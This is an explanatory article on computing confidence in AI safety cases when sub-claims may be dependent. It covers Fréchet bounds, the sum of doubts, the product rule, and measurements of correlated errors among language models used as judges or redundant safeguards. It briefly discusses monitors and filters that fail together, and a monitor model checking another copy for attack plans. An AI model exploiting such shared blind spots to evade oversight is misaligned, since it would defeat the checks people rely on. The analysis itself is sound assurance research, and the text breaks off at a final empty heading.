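# Computing confidence in an AI safety claim when its sub-claims may depend on one another

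## Safety claims, sub-claims and what confidence in them means

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides one main claim, for instance that a company can release an AI model without unacceptable risk, into sub-claims that can be checked separately. Assessors can rarely be certain of any sub-claim. An assessor might be 90% sure of one and 80% sure of another, and must then decide how sure to be of the main claim. That depends on whether one sub-claim being false would make the others more likely to be false. Usually nobody knows whether it would, so assessors need ways to compute or bound their confidence without knowing.

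*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted them in 1965. The automotive, healthcare and high-rise building sectors followed. The AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made them a research agenda in 2024. The practice is still new in AI. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier training run by reinforcement learning (training through rewards) continues, but it treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

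Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. A nuclear or aviation safety case develops with the system from first design to decommissioning, whereas most AI safety cases rely on tests of a finished model. This also affects confidence, since several sub-claims may then depend on the same few tests.

### From evidence to a main claim

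*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the main claim "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two sub-claims support it. The first is that the system would not make conventional cyberattacks easier for attackers in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The second is that it poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Researchers call this an inability argument because it depends on what the model cannot do rather than on the controls around it.

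*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. The word "unacceptable" in the main claim therefore needs a threshold before anyone can assign the claim a probability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" and "does not pose unacceptable risk" as interchangeable, but that does not by itself set the threshold.

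Evidence enters at the bottom of the argument, as test results, reviews or formal proofs. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, which describes their method for building such arguments, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) split the use of evidence into two steps. The first leads from the evidence to a claim about what was measured, and the second leads from that claim to one about what the measurement means. In the cyber example, a test log may show that the model solved few of the hacking exercises. Concluding that the model could not help a real attacker also requires some reason to think that the exercises resemble real attacks. Feakins and colleagues find a gap of this sort in the template from which Barrett and colleagues took their example, where evidence sits directly under the sub-claim about novel attacks with no argument in between.

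Each step of an argument also has conditions that must hold for the step to be sound. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) put these conditions in a side-claim. Where a step splits a claim hazard by hazard, the side-claim is that the list of hazards is complete and that the sub-claims deal with them both individually and in combination. In the cyber example, it would be that conventional and novel attacks together cover every way the model could add to cyber risk. Logically, a side-claim is one more premise, since the parent claim follows if the side-claim and all the sub-claims are true. Bloomfield and Rushby keep it separate because, in their view, such conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt.

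### Confidence and doubt

Confidence in a claim is an assessor's probability that the claim is true. Doubt is one minus confidence, so an assessor with confidence 0.90 has doubt 0.10. Both are degrees of belief, and competent people can disagree about them. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, described a safety-critical system to twelve experts and asked for their judgments in four phases, the last of which included a discussion. Three experts gave the system a very high failure rate. The others, as a group, were about 90% confident that it would fail fewer than one in a hundred times when it had to act.

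Some researchers doubt that such numbers are worth having. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve published methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments, altered the inventors' own examples, and found that every method could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that verbal estimates can be misunderstood too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, for example, decision makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. In 2024 they conceded that the absolute values from their own calculations had little significance, and said the purpose was to compare arguments. They have since proposed new calculations and stopped recommending the earlier ones for general use, because the earlier results hardly depend on how an argument is built. A release decision requires more than a comparison of arguments, since a rule such as "deploy at 95% confidence" makes sense only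 if 95% is meaningful as an absolute value.

The meaning of the confidence number also varies somewhat. Barrett and colleagues describe it as the probability that the argument adequately supports the main claim, which can be lower than the probability that the claim is true. A model may be harmless for a reason that the argument leaves out, so a false sub-claim does not prove the main claim false. If the assessor counts the main claim as established only when every sub-claim and the side-claim hold, the resulting confidence errs on the cautious side.

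Another confusion arises when the claim itself contains a probability. If an assessor is "95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%", the 1% is part of the claim, an upper bound on how often the system fails, while the 95% is how strongly the assessor believes that claim. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sun, and whose record shows that such predictions are wrong one time in twenty. The resulting 95% describes the reliability of the forecasting and is separate from the content of the forecast, which may include a probability of its own.

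The same evidence supports a stricter claim with less confidence. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) gives the example of a protection system that handles 4,603 test demands without a failure. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000 demands, the probability of a run this long without a failure would be about 1% (0.999 to the power 4,603), so the record gives 99% confidence that the rate is lower than that. The same record gives only about 90% confidence that the rate is below one in 2,000.

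Both figures assume that the test demands are independent of one another and representative of real use. If an assessor is 99% confident in those assumptions and counts the claim as false whenever they fail, their doubt in the one-in-1,000 claim is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01, or about 2%. This is double the 1% doubt they would have if they were certain of the assumptions, and more testing of the same kind would not remove the added part. Claims about failure rates need some methods of their own because they involve the probability of failure as well as the assessor's confidence, which is the only probability involved in a true-or-false claim.

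### Conjunction and redundancy

Sub-claims can support a parent claim in two ways. In a conjunction, the parent claim holds only if every sub-claim is true, as when each one deals with a separate hazard. In a redundancy, any one sub-claim is enough. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) calls these "complementary" and "alternative" respectively, and illustrates redundancy with the claim that a system is fit for use, which conclusive tests and a formal verification each support independently. Safeguards can be redundant in the same sense, as when a prompt filter and an output monitor could each stop an attack alone.

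A conjunction and a redundancy may look the same in a diagram, since both can appear as one box with several boxes under it. But adding a sub-claim to a conjunction can never raise confidence in the parent, while adding one to a redundancy can never lower it. Bloomfield and Littlewood give the standard illustration of what redundancy might achieve. Two independent arguments that each give 90% confidence in the same claim would together give 99%, because the chance that both fail is 0.10 × 0.10.

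They doubt that real arguments behave this way. Suppose one argument is a mathematical proof that some software has no faults and the other is a long run of tests. A single test failure would also refute the proof's conclusion.

### Independence, dependence and covariance

Two claims A and B are independent if learning whether one is true leaves the probability of the other unchanged. The probability that both are true is then the product of their separate probabilities. Under positive dependence, the truth of one claim makes the other more probable; under negative dependence, it makes the other less probable. Covariance measures the departure from independence:

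cov(A, B) = P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)

It is zero for independent claims, above zero under positive dependence and below zero under negative dependence. The following table gives one possible joint distribution (the probability of each combination of true and false) for two claims with confidence 0.90 each.

| | B true | B false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A true** | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| **A false** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
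| **Total** | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The product of the two confidences is 0.81, so the covariance is 0.85 − 0.81 = 0.04. Independent claims would give the entries 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01 with the same totals, so an assessor who knows only the totals cannot tell the two tables apart.

The covariance's effect on the parent claim depends on the structure of the step. In a conjunction, it raises confidence from 0.81 to 0.85. In a redundancy, where the parent fails only if both sub-claims are false, it lowers confidence from 0.99 to 0.95, which makes the doubt five times what it would be under independence. Positive dependence therefore helps a conjunction by the same amount as it harms a redundancy, and negative dependence has the opposite effects. Bloomfield and Littlewood think it is at least theoretically possible to create negative dependence deliberately, because someone who knows the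 weaknesses of one argument can construct a second that avoids them. The pair may then do better than independent arguments would.

### Coinciding failures and shared unknowns

The word "dependence" covers two different things in this field, and people often take evidence about one for evidence about the other.

Components can fail on the same cases. Suppose a developer puts two filters in front of a model, and each misses 100 out of 1,000 test attacks. If the filters failed independently, about 10 attacks would get past both. If 50 do, the filters clearly tend to fail together. This tendency describes how the filters behave over many cases, and the developer can estimate it by counting the attacks that both miss.

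An assessor's doubts about several claims can also rest on the same unknown, such as a shared dataset, evaluation method, base model or team. There are no cases to count here, because the claim that the first filter misses no more than 10% of real attacks is either true or false, as is the matching claim about the second filter. Suppose both claims come from tests on one dataset, and the assessor is 80% confident that the dataset resembles real attacks. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that both claims are true if it does, and that each independently has a 50% chance of being true if it does not. Confidence is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90 in each claim and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85 in both, as in the table above.

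In that calculation, the assessor's doubts about the two filters would be correlated even if the filters missed entirely different attacks. Conversely, two filters with a common blind spot may repeatedly let the same attacks through, while an assessor who has separate, sound measurements of each has nearly independent doubts about their miss rates. Counting the attacks that both filters miss on a test set also does not show whether the test set is any good, and if it is not, the count may be misleading.

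Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from ordinary software in which programmers write a system from a specification, and testers use the same specification to build the oracle, which decides whether a test result is correct. If the specification is right, the system is correct with probability 99% and the oracle with probability 95%. If the specification is wrong, these probabilities fall to 50% and 2%. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that they invented the numbers, but a faulty system really can pass its tests because the tests contain the same mistake.

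Using separate teams does not necessarily solve this problem. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite research showing that physicists worldwide were still overconfident about the accuracy of their measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light, after more than a century of work.

### Three sub-claims

Bloomfield and Rushby compare formulas on a small example that is also useful for comparing other methods. One step of an argument has three sub-claims, in which the assessor has confidence 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, so the doubts are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. The parent claim requires all three sub-claims to be true. The example is abstract, but in a cyber inability argument the sub-claims might be that the test exercises resemble real attacks, that the testers drew out the model's full ability, and that attackers will not be able to improve the model after release. The same team may well have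 designed the exercises and run the tests, and all three judgments concern the same base model, so the assessor has reason to suspect dependence but no measurement of it.

The assessor's confidence in each of the three sub-claims does not determine how confident they should be that all three are true. Three true-or-false claims have eight possible combinations, each with an unknown probability. The three confidences and the rule that the probabilities add up to one give only four equations for these eight unknowns. The assessor can accept the range between the Fréchet bounds, or narrow it with further information or assumptions about how the sub-claims depend on one another.

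## Bounds that hold whatever the dependence

For the three sub-claims with confidence 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, an assessor's confidence that all three are true must lie between 0.55 and 0.80. Their confidence that at least one is true must lie between 0.90 and 1. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. They follow only from the separate confidences and the basic rules of probability, so they hold however the sub-claims depend on one another.

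Let p₁, …, pₙ be the confidences in n sub-claims. For a conjunction, the bounds are

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

and for a redundancy they are

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one true) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

### Deriving the bounds

Confidence in a conjunction can be no higher than confidence in its weakest sub-claim, because the conjunction can be true only if that sub-claim is true. In the example, this upper bound is 0.80.

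Adding up the doubts gives the lower bound. The conjunction is false if at least one sub-claim is false. The sum of the doubts counts the probability of each combination with one false sub-claim once, each with two twice, and so on. The sum is therefore at least the probability that the conjunction is false, and it is larger whenever two sub-claims can be false together. This is the union bound, or Boole's inequality. In the example, the doubts add up to 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.45, which leaves confidence of at least 0.55.

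In work on safety cases the same rule goes by the name "sum of doubts":

doubt(parent) ≤ min(1, d₁ + … + dₙ)

Replacing each doubt d with 1 − p turns this into the lower bound above, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out. The term n − 1 appears because the confidences of n certain claims would add up to n, and the conjunction's confidence falls below 1 by at most the difference between n and the sum of the actual confidences.

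The bounds for redundancy follow from exchanging true and false. A redundant set fails only if every sub-claim is false. The probability of that cannot exceed the smallest doubt, 0.10, so confidence in the parent is at least 0.90. The three doubts are also small enough that the sub-claims might never all be false together, so confidence could be as high as 1.

### Why the bounds cannot be tighter

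The Fréchet bounds are sharp, meaning that for each bound, some joint distribution with the given confidences reaches it. The table shows two such distributions for the example, where A, B and C are the sub-claims with confidence 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

| False sub-claims | Disjoint doubts | Nested doubts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| A only | 0.10 | 0 |
| B only | 0.15 | 0 |
| C only | 0.20 | 0.05 |
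| B and C | 0 | 0.05 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0.10 |

In both columns, A is false with probability 0.10, B with 0.15 and C with 0.20. When the doubts are disjoint, no two sub-claims are false together, so the doubts add up to 0.45 and the conjunction has confidence 0.55. When they are nested, A is false only when B is false, and B only when C is false. The conjunction is then false exactly when C is false, so it has confidence 0.80.

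Both columns are valid probability distributions. Fréchet (1940), in *Conditions d'existence de systèmes d'événements associés à certaines probabilités*, showed that any non-negative probabilities for the combinations describe a possible set of events if they add up to one. His construction divides a line of length one into segments as long as the probabilities and picks a point on it at random. Any weighted average of the two columns also leaves the three separate confidences unchanged. Equal weights put the conjunction at 0.675, and varying the weights gives every value from 0.55 to 0.80. The product rule, which assumes independence, gives 0.612, one value in this range.

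If the doubts add up to more than one, they don't fit side by side on the line, but they cover a circle of circumference one when laid end to end around it. At least one sub-claim is then false at every point, so the lower bound of zero is also attainable.

Dependence has the opposite effect on a redundancy. The best case is disjoint doubts, where at least one of the three sub-claims is always true, and the worst is nested doubts, where all three are false with probability 0.10. An assessor therefore cannot be cautious throughout a safety case by assuming the same kind of dependence everywhere.

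### How the interval grows

Each sub-claim added to a conjunction reduces the lower bound by the probability that the sub-claim is false, but it reduces the upper bound only if it is less probable than all the others. The interval therefore widens as an argument grows.

| Number of sub-claims | Confidence 0.95 in each | Confidence 0.99 in each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.75 to 0.95 | 0.95 to 0.99 |
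| 10 | 0.50 to 0.95 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| 20 | 0 to 0.95 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| 100 | 0 to 0.95 | 0 to 0.99 |

The lower bound reaches zero once the doubts add up to one, as it did for part of the cyber case that Barrett and colleagues examined. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) state this condition as an average in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. If n components must all work, the bound is zero whenever their mean reliability is at most 1 − 1/n. They study chains of AI agents, where four agents that each succeed 75% of the time have a guaranteed joint success rate of zero. They write that giving up the independence assumption produces "a number that is right and useless". That is fair for their four agents, but less so for a short argument from strong sub-claims, since three sub-claims at 0.99 give an interval only two percentage points wide.

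Dividing a claim into smaller ones does not by itself lower the bound. If an assessor has doubt 0.10 in a claim and splits it into two parts with doubt 0.05 each, the lower bound is still 0.90. But if assessors give every sub-claim the same round figure, such as 95% confidence, however little it covers, splitting the argument further adds doubt that they don't actually have.

Adding redundant sub-claims does not reduce the lower bound on confidence, but it may not raise it either. With ten safeguards that each give 90% confidence, the lower bound is still 90%, because all ten might fail in the same circumstances. A new safeguard raises the bound only if it gives more confidence than the best existing one, or if the assessor knows something about how the safeguards depend on one another.

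*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems and the controls around them, requires these bounds unless someone has shown that the controls are independent. If one control fails with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.2, its rule puts the probability that both fail between 0 and 0.1. Similarly, when harm can arise by several routes and nobody knows how much they overlap, it takes the sum of the expected losses over the routes as a safe upper limit on the total expected loss.

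*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) adds up both the failure rates and the doubts about them, and neither sum requires independence. Suppose an AI agent must obey three rules, and for each rule there is 95% confidence that the agent breaks it in at most 1% of runs. Then there is at least 85% confidence that the agent breaks one or more rules in at most 3% of runs. The 3% is the sum of the three 1% limits, and the 85% is what remains after subtracting the three 5% doubts from 100%.

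### From Boole to Adams

The lower bound for two claims is older than Fréchet. The British logician Augustus De Morgan applied it to the argument that if most men in a company have coats and most have waistcoats, some have both. If 60 men out of 100 have coats and 70 have waistcoats, at least 30 must have both. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, which refers students to De Morgan's *Formal Logic* of 1847, warns that arguments from overlapping counts "must be used with caution" because the counts are often compatible with no overlap.

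In 1854, George Boole extended the bound to any number of events, n, with the sum of their probabilities minus (n − 1) as the lower limit. The inequalities are now named after Fréchet because of his later work, beginning with *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales* (Fréchet, 1935). In a 1940 paper, Fréchet listed Boole first among the people who had studied such relations and called the assumption of independence convenient but narrow.

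Wassily Hoeffding in 1940 and Fréchet in 1951 dealt with measured quantities, for which a claim takes the form "this quantity is below a certain value". *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) gives the result for two quantities. If the first is below its chosen value with probability u and the second with probability v, then the probability that both are below their chosen values is between max(0, u + v − 1) and min(u, v). Many authors call these limits the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, after both men.

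Philosophers arrived at the sum of doubts from logic. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. A theorem usually associated with the philosopher Ernest Adams states that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises, where "uncertainty" means what safety researchers call doubt. This follows because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the union bound limits the probability of that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the result to Patrick Suppes in 1966. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, cite proofs by Adams and Suppes and remark that probability theorists apparently knew it already.

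Adams's theorem covers a whole argument at once, however many steps it has. If the parent claim in the example joins one more sub-claim with doubt 0.05 to support a main claim, the doubt in the main claim is at most 0.50. The bound would be the same if all four sub-claims were in a single list, so the sum of doubts is insensitive to how a safety case is arranged. When two branches rely on the same assumption, adding doubts step by step counts that assumption's doubt twice. But the assumption is only one premise of the whole argument, so the assessor may count it once.

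The theorem applies only to valid arguments, and evidence rarely proves a claim outright. The assessor therefore has to add the missing link as a premise, such as "if the model fails these exercises, it cannot help a real attacker", and assign that premise its own doubt.

Adams and Levine also give a partial converse. If the premises are consistent and the conclusion needs every one of them, the conclusion's uncertainty can equal the sum of the premises' uncertainties, or one if the sum exceeds one. They conclude that someone whose premises each have uncertainty ε must either keep to about 1/ε premises or build in redundancy. For ε = 0.05 the limit is about 20 premises, though the table above shows that exactly 20 is already too many.

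### Arguments that can survive a false premise

Many arguments combine conjunction and redundancy. Suppose the parent claim needs A and at least one of B and C. It fails if A is false, which has probability 0.10, or if B and C are both false, which has probability at most 0.15. The doubt is therefore at most 0.25, compared with at most 0.45 if all three sub-claims were necessary.

If any two of the three sub-claims are enough to support the parent claim, the parent fails only when at least two sub-claims are false. Each such case is counted at least twice in the total doubt of 0.45, so the probability that the parent fails is at most half of that, or 0.225. The table gives the resulting lower bounds, all of which are sharp.

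| The parent claim needs | Lower bound on confidence |
|---|---|
| All three sub-claims | 0.55 |
| A, and either B or C | 0.75 |
| Any two of the three | 0.775 |
| Any one of the three | 0.90 |

Adams and Levine apply the same reasoning to a survey in which each of 1,000 people reports being a Democrat and each report has doubt 0.02. The doubts add up to 20, so they guarantee no probability above zero that all the reports are correct. But the conclusion that more than 900 of these people are Democrats fails only if at least 100 reports are wrong. On average 20 are wrong, so the probability of failure is at most 20/100 = 0.2. The guarantee improves because this conclusion tolerates up to 99 errors, and it requires no assumption about how the errors depend on one another.

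Calculating such bounds in stages can make them looser than necessary. "Any two of the three" can be written as a redundancy among three conjunctions: A and B, A and C, or B and C. Their lower bounds are 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65, and the rule for redundancy keeps the largest, 0.75. This is valid but slightly below the sharp bound of 0.775, because the staged calculation ignores that the same sub-claims appear in several conjunctions.

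### Lotteries and prefaces

The philosopher Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox shows that high confidence in every part of an argument does not guarantee high confidence in the whole. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, confidence that any particular ticket will lose is 0.999, yet the claim that all 1,000 will lose is certainly false. Each ticket carries a doubt of 0.001, and because two tickets cannot both win, these doubts are disjoint and add up to exactly 1.

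Something similar could happen in a safety case. Suppose a developer knows that someone has tampered with one of ten data sources but has no idea which. The claim "this source is clean" has confidence 0.90 for each source, but the claim that all ten are clean has confidence zero. An assessor who looked at the ten claims separately would find none of them alarming.

In the related preface paradox, an author believes every statement in a book but admits in the preface that the book probably contains a mistake. Suppose the book has 300 statements, each with confidence 0.99. The doubts add up to 3, so the probability that the book has no errors could be anything from 0 to 0.99. It would be near the top if the author had copied everything from one source that is either wholly reliable or wholly unreliable. If the errors were independent, it would be about 0.05.

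A conclusion from two, three or four well-supported premises is much less exposed to accumulated doubt than one from many, as Adams and Levine observe, but the total doubt may still be unacceptable. In the common example, the parent claim is more likely true than false under any dependence, but its doubt could be as high as 0.45, and few people would release a dangerous system with that much doubt.

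They also point out that confidence falls to the limit only if the dependence is extreme. For confidence in the example to be as low as 0.55, an assessor who learned that any one sub-claim was false would have to become certain of the other two. In the cyber case, learning that the test exercises did not resemble real attacks would have to make the assessor certain that the testers had drawn out the model's full ability. Hardly anyone would reason that way, and if the same team did both jobs, the news ought to make the assessor less confident that the testers had done so. The assessor's actual confidence is therefore probably above 0.55.

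### What "conservative" means

Bloomfield and Rushby call the results of the sum of doubts "highly conservative". For a conjunction, the results are conservative only in that they assume the least favourable dependence possible. The lower bound is guaranteed only if the confidences entered into it are not too high.

Suppose the assessor in the example has overlooked a fault in a dataset that bears on all three sub-claims, and each confidence should have been 0.10 lower. The correct figures are then 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, and the lower bound falls from 0.55 to 0.25. The error in the bound is the sum of the errors in the inputs. The bound allows for any dependence between the truth of the sub-claims, but it gives no protection against a mistake that inflates the assessor's confidence in all of them.

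Leaving out a premise has the same effect as giving it a confidence of 1. If the example also depends on a side-claim with doubt 0.05, such as the claim that the list of hazards is complete, the correct lower bound is 0.50. Similarly, *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* requires a separate argument that a test-suite result generalises before the result can enter the sum as a limit on the failure rate in real use.

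Risk estimates used as inputs can be wrong, as they were before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that engineers had serious concerns about how the shuttle's O-ring seals would behave in the cold, while managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated how much was unknown. A more cautious rule for combining such estimates would not have corrected them.

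The inputs do not have to be exact, however. Adams and Levine use upper limits on the premises' uncertainties, so the lower bound on the conclusion still holds if the true uncertainties are smaller. An assessor who is unsure whether to assign a sub-claim 0.85 or 0.90 can enter 0.85. In the example, this lowers the bound from 0.55 to 0.50, which is valid for either figure.

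## What assuming independence does, and what measurements show

Assessors who want one figure instead of the range between the Fréchet bounds usually multiply. The product rule multiplies the confidences in a conjunction and the doubts in a redundancy:

confidence(conjunction) = p₁ × … × pₙ

doubt(redundancy) = d₁ × … × dₙ

In the common example, the confidence that all three sub-claims are true is 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.612. If any one of them is enough, the doubt is 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.003, so the confidence is 0.997.

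Both results are exact if the sub-claims are independent. Otherwise, the product is usually wrong, but often in a predictable direction.

### The sign of the error

For two claims, the error is exactly the covariance. In a conjunction this is true by definition, and in a redundancy it follows because probabilities add up to one:

P(both false) = 1 − p₁ − p₂ + P(both true) = d₁d₂ + cov

Correlation is the covariance divided by √(p₁d₁p₂d₂), which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1. For two claims, each with confidence 0.90, the divisor is 0.09, so a correlation of 0.5 means a covariance of 0.045.

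| | Independent | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.81 | 0.855 |
| Exactly one true | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Both false | 0.01 | 0.055 |

An assessor who multiplied the probabilities in this example, as if the sub-claims were independent, would underestimate confidence in a conjunction by 4.5 percentage points, which at worst delays a system that is fit for release. For a redundancy, they would put the doubt at 1% when it should be 5.5%.

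Bhardwaj and colleagues extend the formula to any number of claims. For a conjunction of three, the error is

cov(A, B and C) + p_A × cov(B, C)

where "B and C" counts as a single claim. The product is therefore too low if A has positive covariance with the conjunction of B and C, and B has positive covariance with C. Positive covariance within every pair is not enough. Take three claims with confidence 0.90, and suppose that two of them are never false without the third, and that all three are false with probability 0.011. Independence would make each pair false together with probability 0.01, so every pair has slightly positive covariance. Yet all three are true with probability 0.722, which is below the product of 0.729. All three are false eleven times as often as the product of the doubts, 0.001, would suggest.

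### What the assumption is worth

In a conjunction with small doubts, independence adds very little confidence. Writing the product in terms of doubts shows why:

(1 − 0.10)(1 − 0.15)(1 − 0.20) = 1 − 0.45 + 0.065 − 0.003 = 0.612

The first two terms give the lower Fréchet bound, 0.55. The 0.065 is the sum of the products of each pair of doubts (0.015 + 0.020 + 0.030). For any number of sub-claims, the product exceeds the lower bound by at most the sum of these pairwise products, which is tiny when the doubts are small.

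| Sub-claims | Conjunction, product rule | Conjunction, worst case | Redundancy, product rule | Redundancy, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common example | 0.388 | 0.45 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 3 with doubt 0.01 | 0.0297 | 0.03 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| 10 with doubt 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.01 |
| 10 with doubt 0.10 | 0.65 | 1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.10 |

Each entry is the doubt in the parent claim. For a conjunction of ten sub-claims, each at 99% confidence, dropping the independence assumption raises the doubt from 9.6% to 10%. The gap becomes large only when many sub-claims have substantial doubt, as in the last row, where even the product rule gives 65% doubt.

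When safeguards are redundant, assuming independence can lower the computed probability that they all fail by many orders of magnitude. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses the case in the last row, with ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, and one in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

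Much weaker dependence is enough to spoil the result. If a single flaw would defeat all ten techniques and has a 1% chance of being present, the probability that all ten fail is at least 1%. For two safeguards with the same failure probability d and correlation ρ, the true probability of joint failure is larger than the product by a factor of

1 + ρ(1 − d)/d

If two safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures have a correlation of only 0.1, both fail together 1.9 times as often as they would if they were independent. This factor rises to about 11 for safeguards that fail one time in a hundred and about 101 for those that fail one time in a thousand. The more reliable the safeguards, the more the claimed benefit of combining them depends on independence.

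### When dependence could be negative

For a conjunction of two claims, the product rule overstates confidence only when the claims are negatively dependent. Doubts about rival possibilities create this kind of dependence, as in the earlier example of ten data sources, exactly one of which has been tampered with. The product rule gives 0.35 confidence that all ten are clean, but the correct figure is zero.

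Negative dependence also arises when the same unknown quantity supports one claim and undermines another. Suppose a developer argues that a model is too weak to plan a serious attack, and that a second copy can spot attack plans in the first copy's output. If the model is more capable than the developer thinks, the first claim is more likely to be false and the second more likely to be true. Similarly, making a filter stricter makes the claim that it stops harmful requests more likely to be true, and the claim that it lets ordinary requests through less likely to be true.

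When confidence in each sub-claim is high, however, negative dependence can only be weak. Two claims that each have confidence 0.90 cannot have a correlation below −0.11, because the probability that both are false cannot be less than zero. When sub-claims share a team, a dataset or a base model, a mistake in the shared part usually counts against all of them, which makes the dependence positive.

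### Shared mistakes among AI models

Engineers tested the independence assumption on software long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, so that if one program has a fault, the others can compensate. As *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts, Knight and Leveson found that such programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Nogueira and colleagues have since found the same pattern in programs that twelve AI models wrote for 224 problems. Majority votes among five of these programs improved reliability by less than half as much as they would have if the programs had failed independently.

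*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions) and HuggingFace (349 models and 12,032 questions). On Helm, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they picked among the three wrong options at random. On HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected by chance.

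Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company, architecture and size. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

These figures matter for any check that compares two models' answers, because the check misses an error when both models give the same wrong answer. The figures leave out how often both models are wrong, so they don't measure covariance. Random choice is also a low baseline, because models may favour particular answer positions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used a stricter baseline that preserves how often each model picks each wrong option. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same wrong answer to 10 of the 15 questions that both got wrong (67%), against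 a baseline of 31%. The sample is very small, and the excess was not statistically significant for the largest Claude model Ding tried.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between errors directly. Nine models from seven developers each judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A judgement counted as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes with a formula from survey statistics:

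effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

This is the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as that of the k correlated ones. As k grows, this number approaches 1/0.391, or about 2.6, so any number of judges with this correlation would be worth fewer than three independent ones.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% under independence. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Choosing judges from different developers did not help. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined judges from different developers, and a panel of the best judge from each developer was equivalent to only 1.9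 independent votes.

Some of this correlation could come from ambiguous items, on which a model may reasonably disagree with most annotators. But when Kohli kept only the 179 items on which at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was still worth just 2.7 independent votes. On a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers, it was worth 2.0.

Redundancy can help even when majority voting does poorly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If one correct objection were enough to stop an unsafe action, only 1.6% of unsafe actions would get past all 15 models at the same error rate, though so many objectors would probably also block many harmless actions.

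The benefit of redundancy is limited by how often every member fails at once, which pairwise correlations do not determine. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models a set of mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted, or 5.2%. A dependence model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but the prediction was too low for the same reason as in the three-claim example above, where each pair looked nearly independent but the three together did not.

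### An experiment on sharing a model

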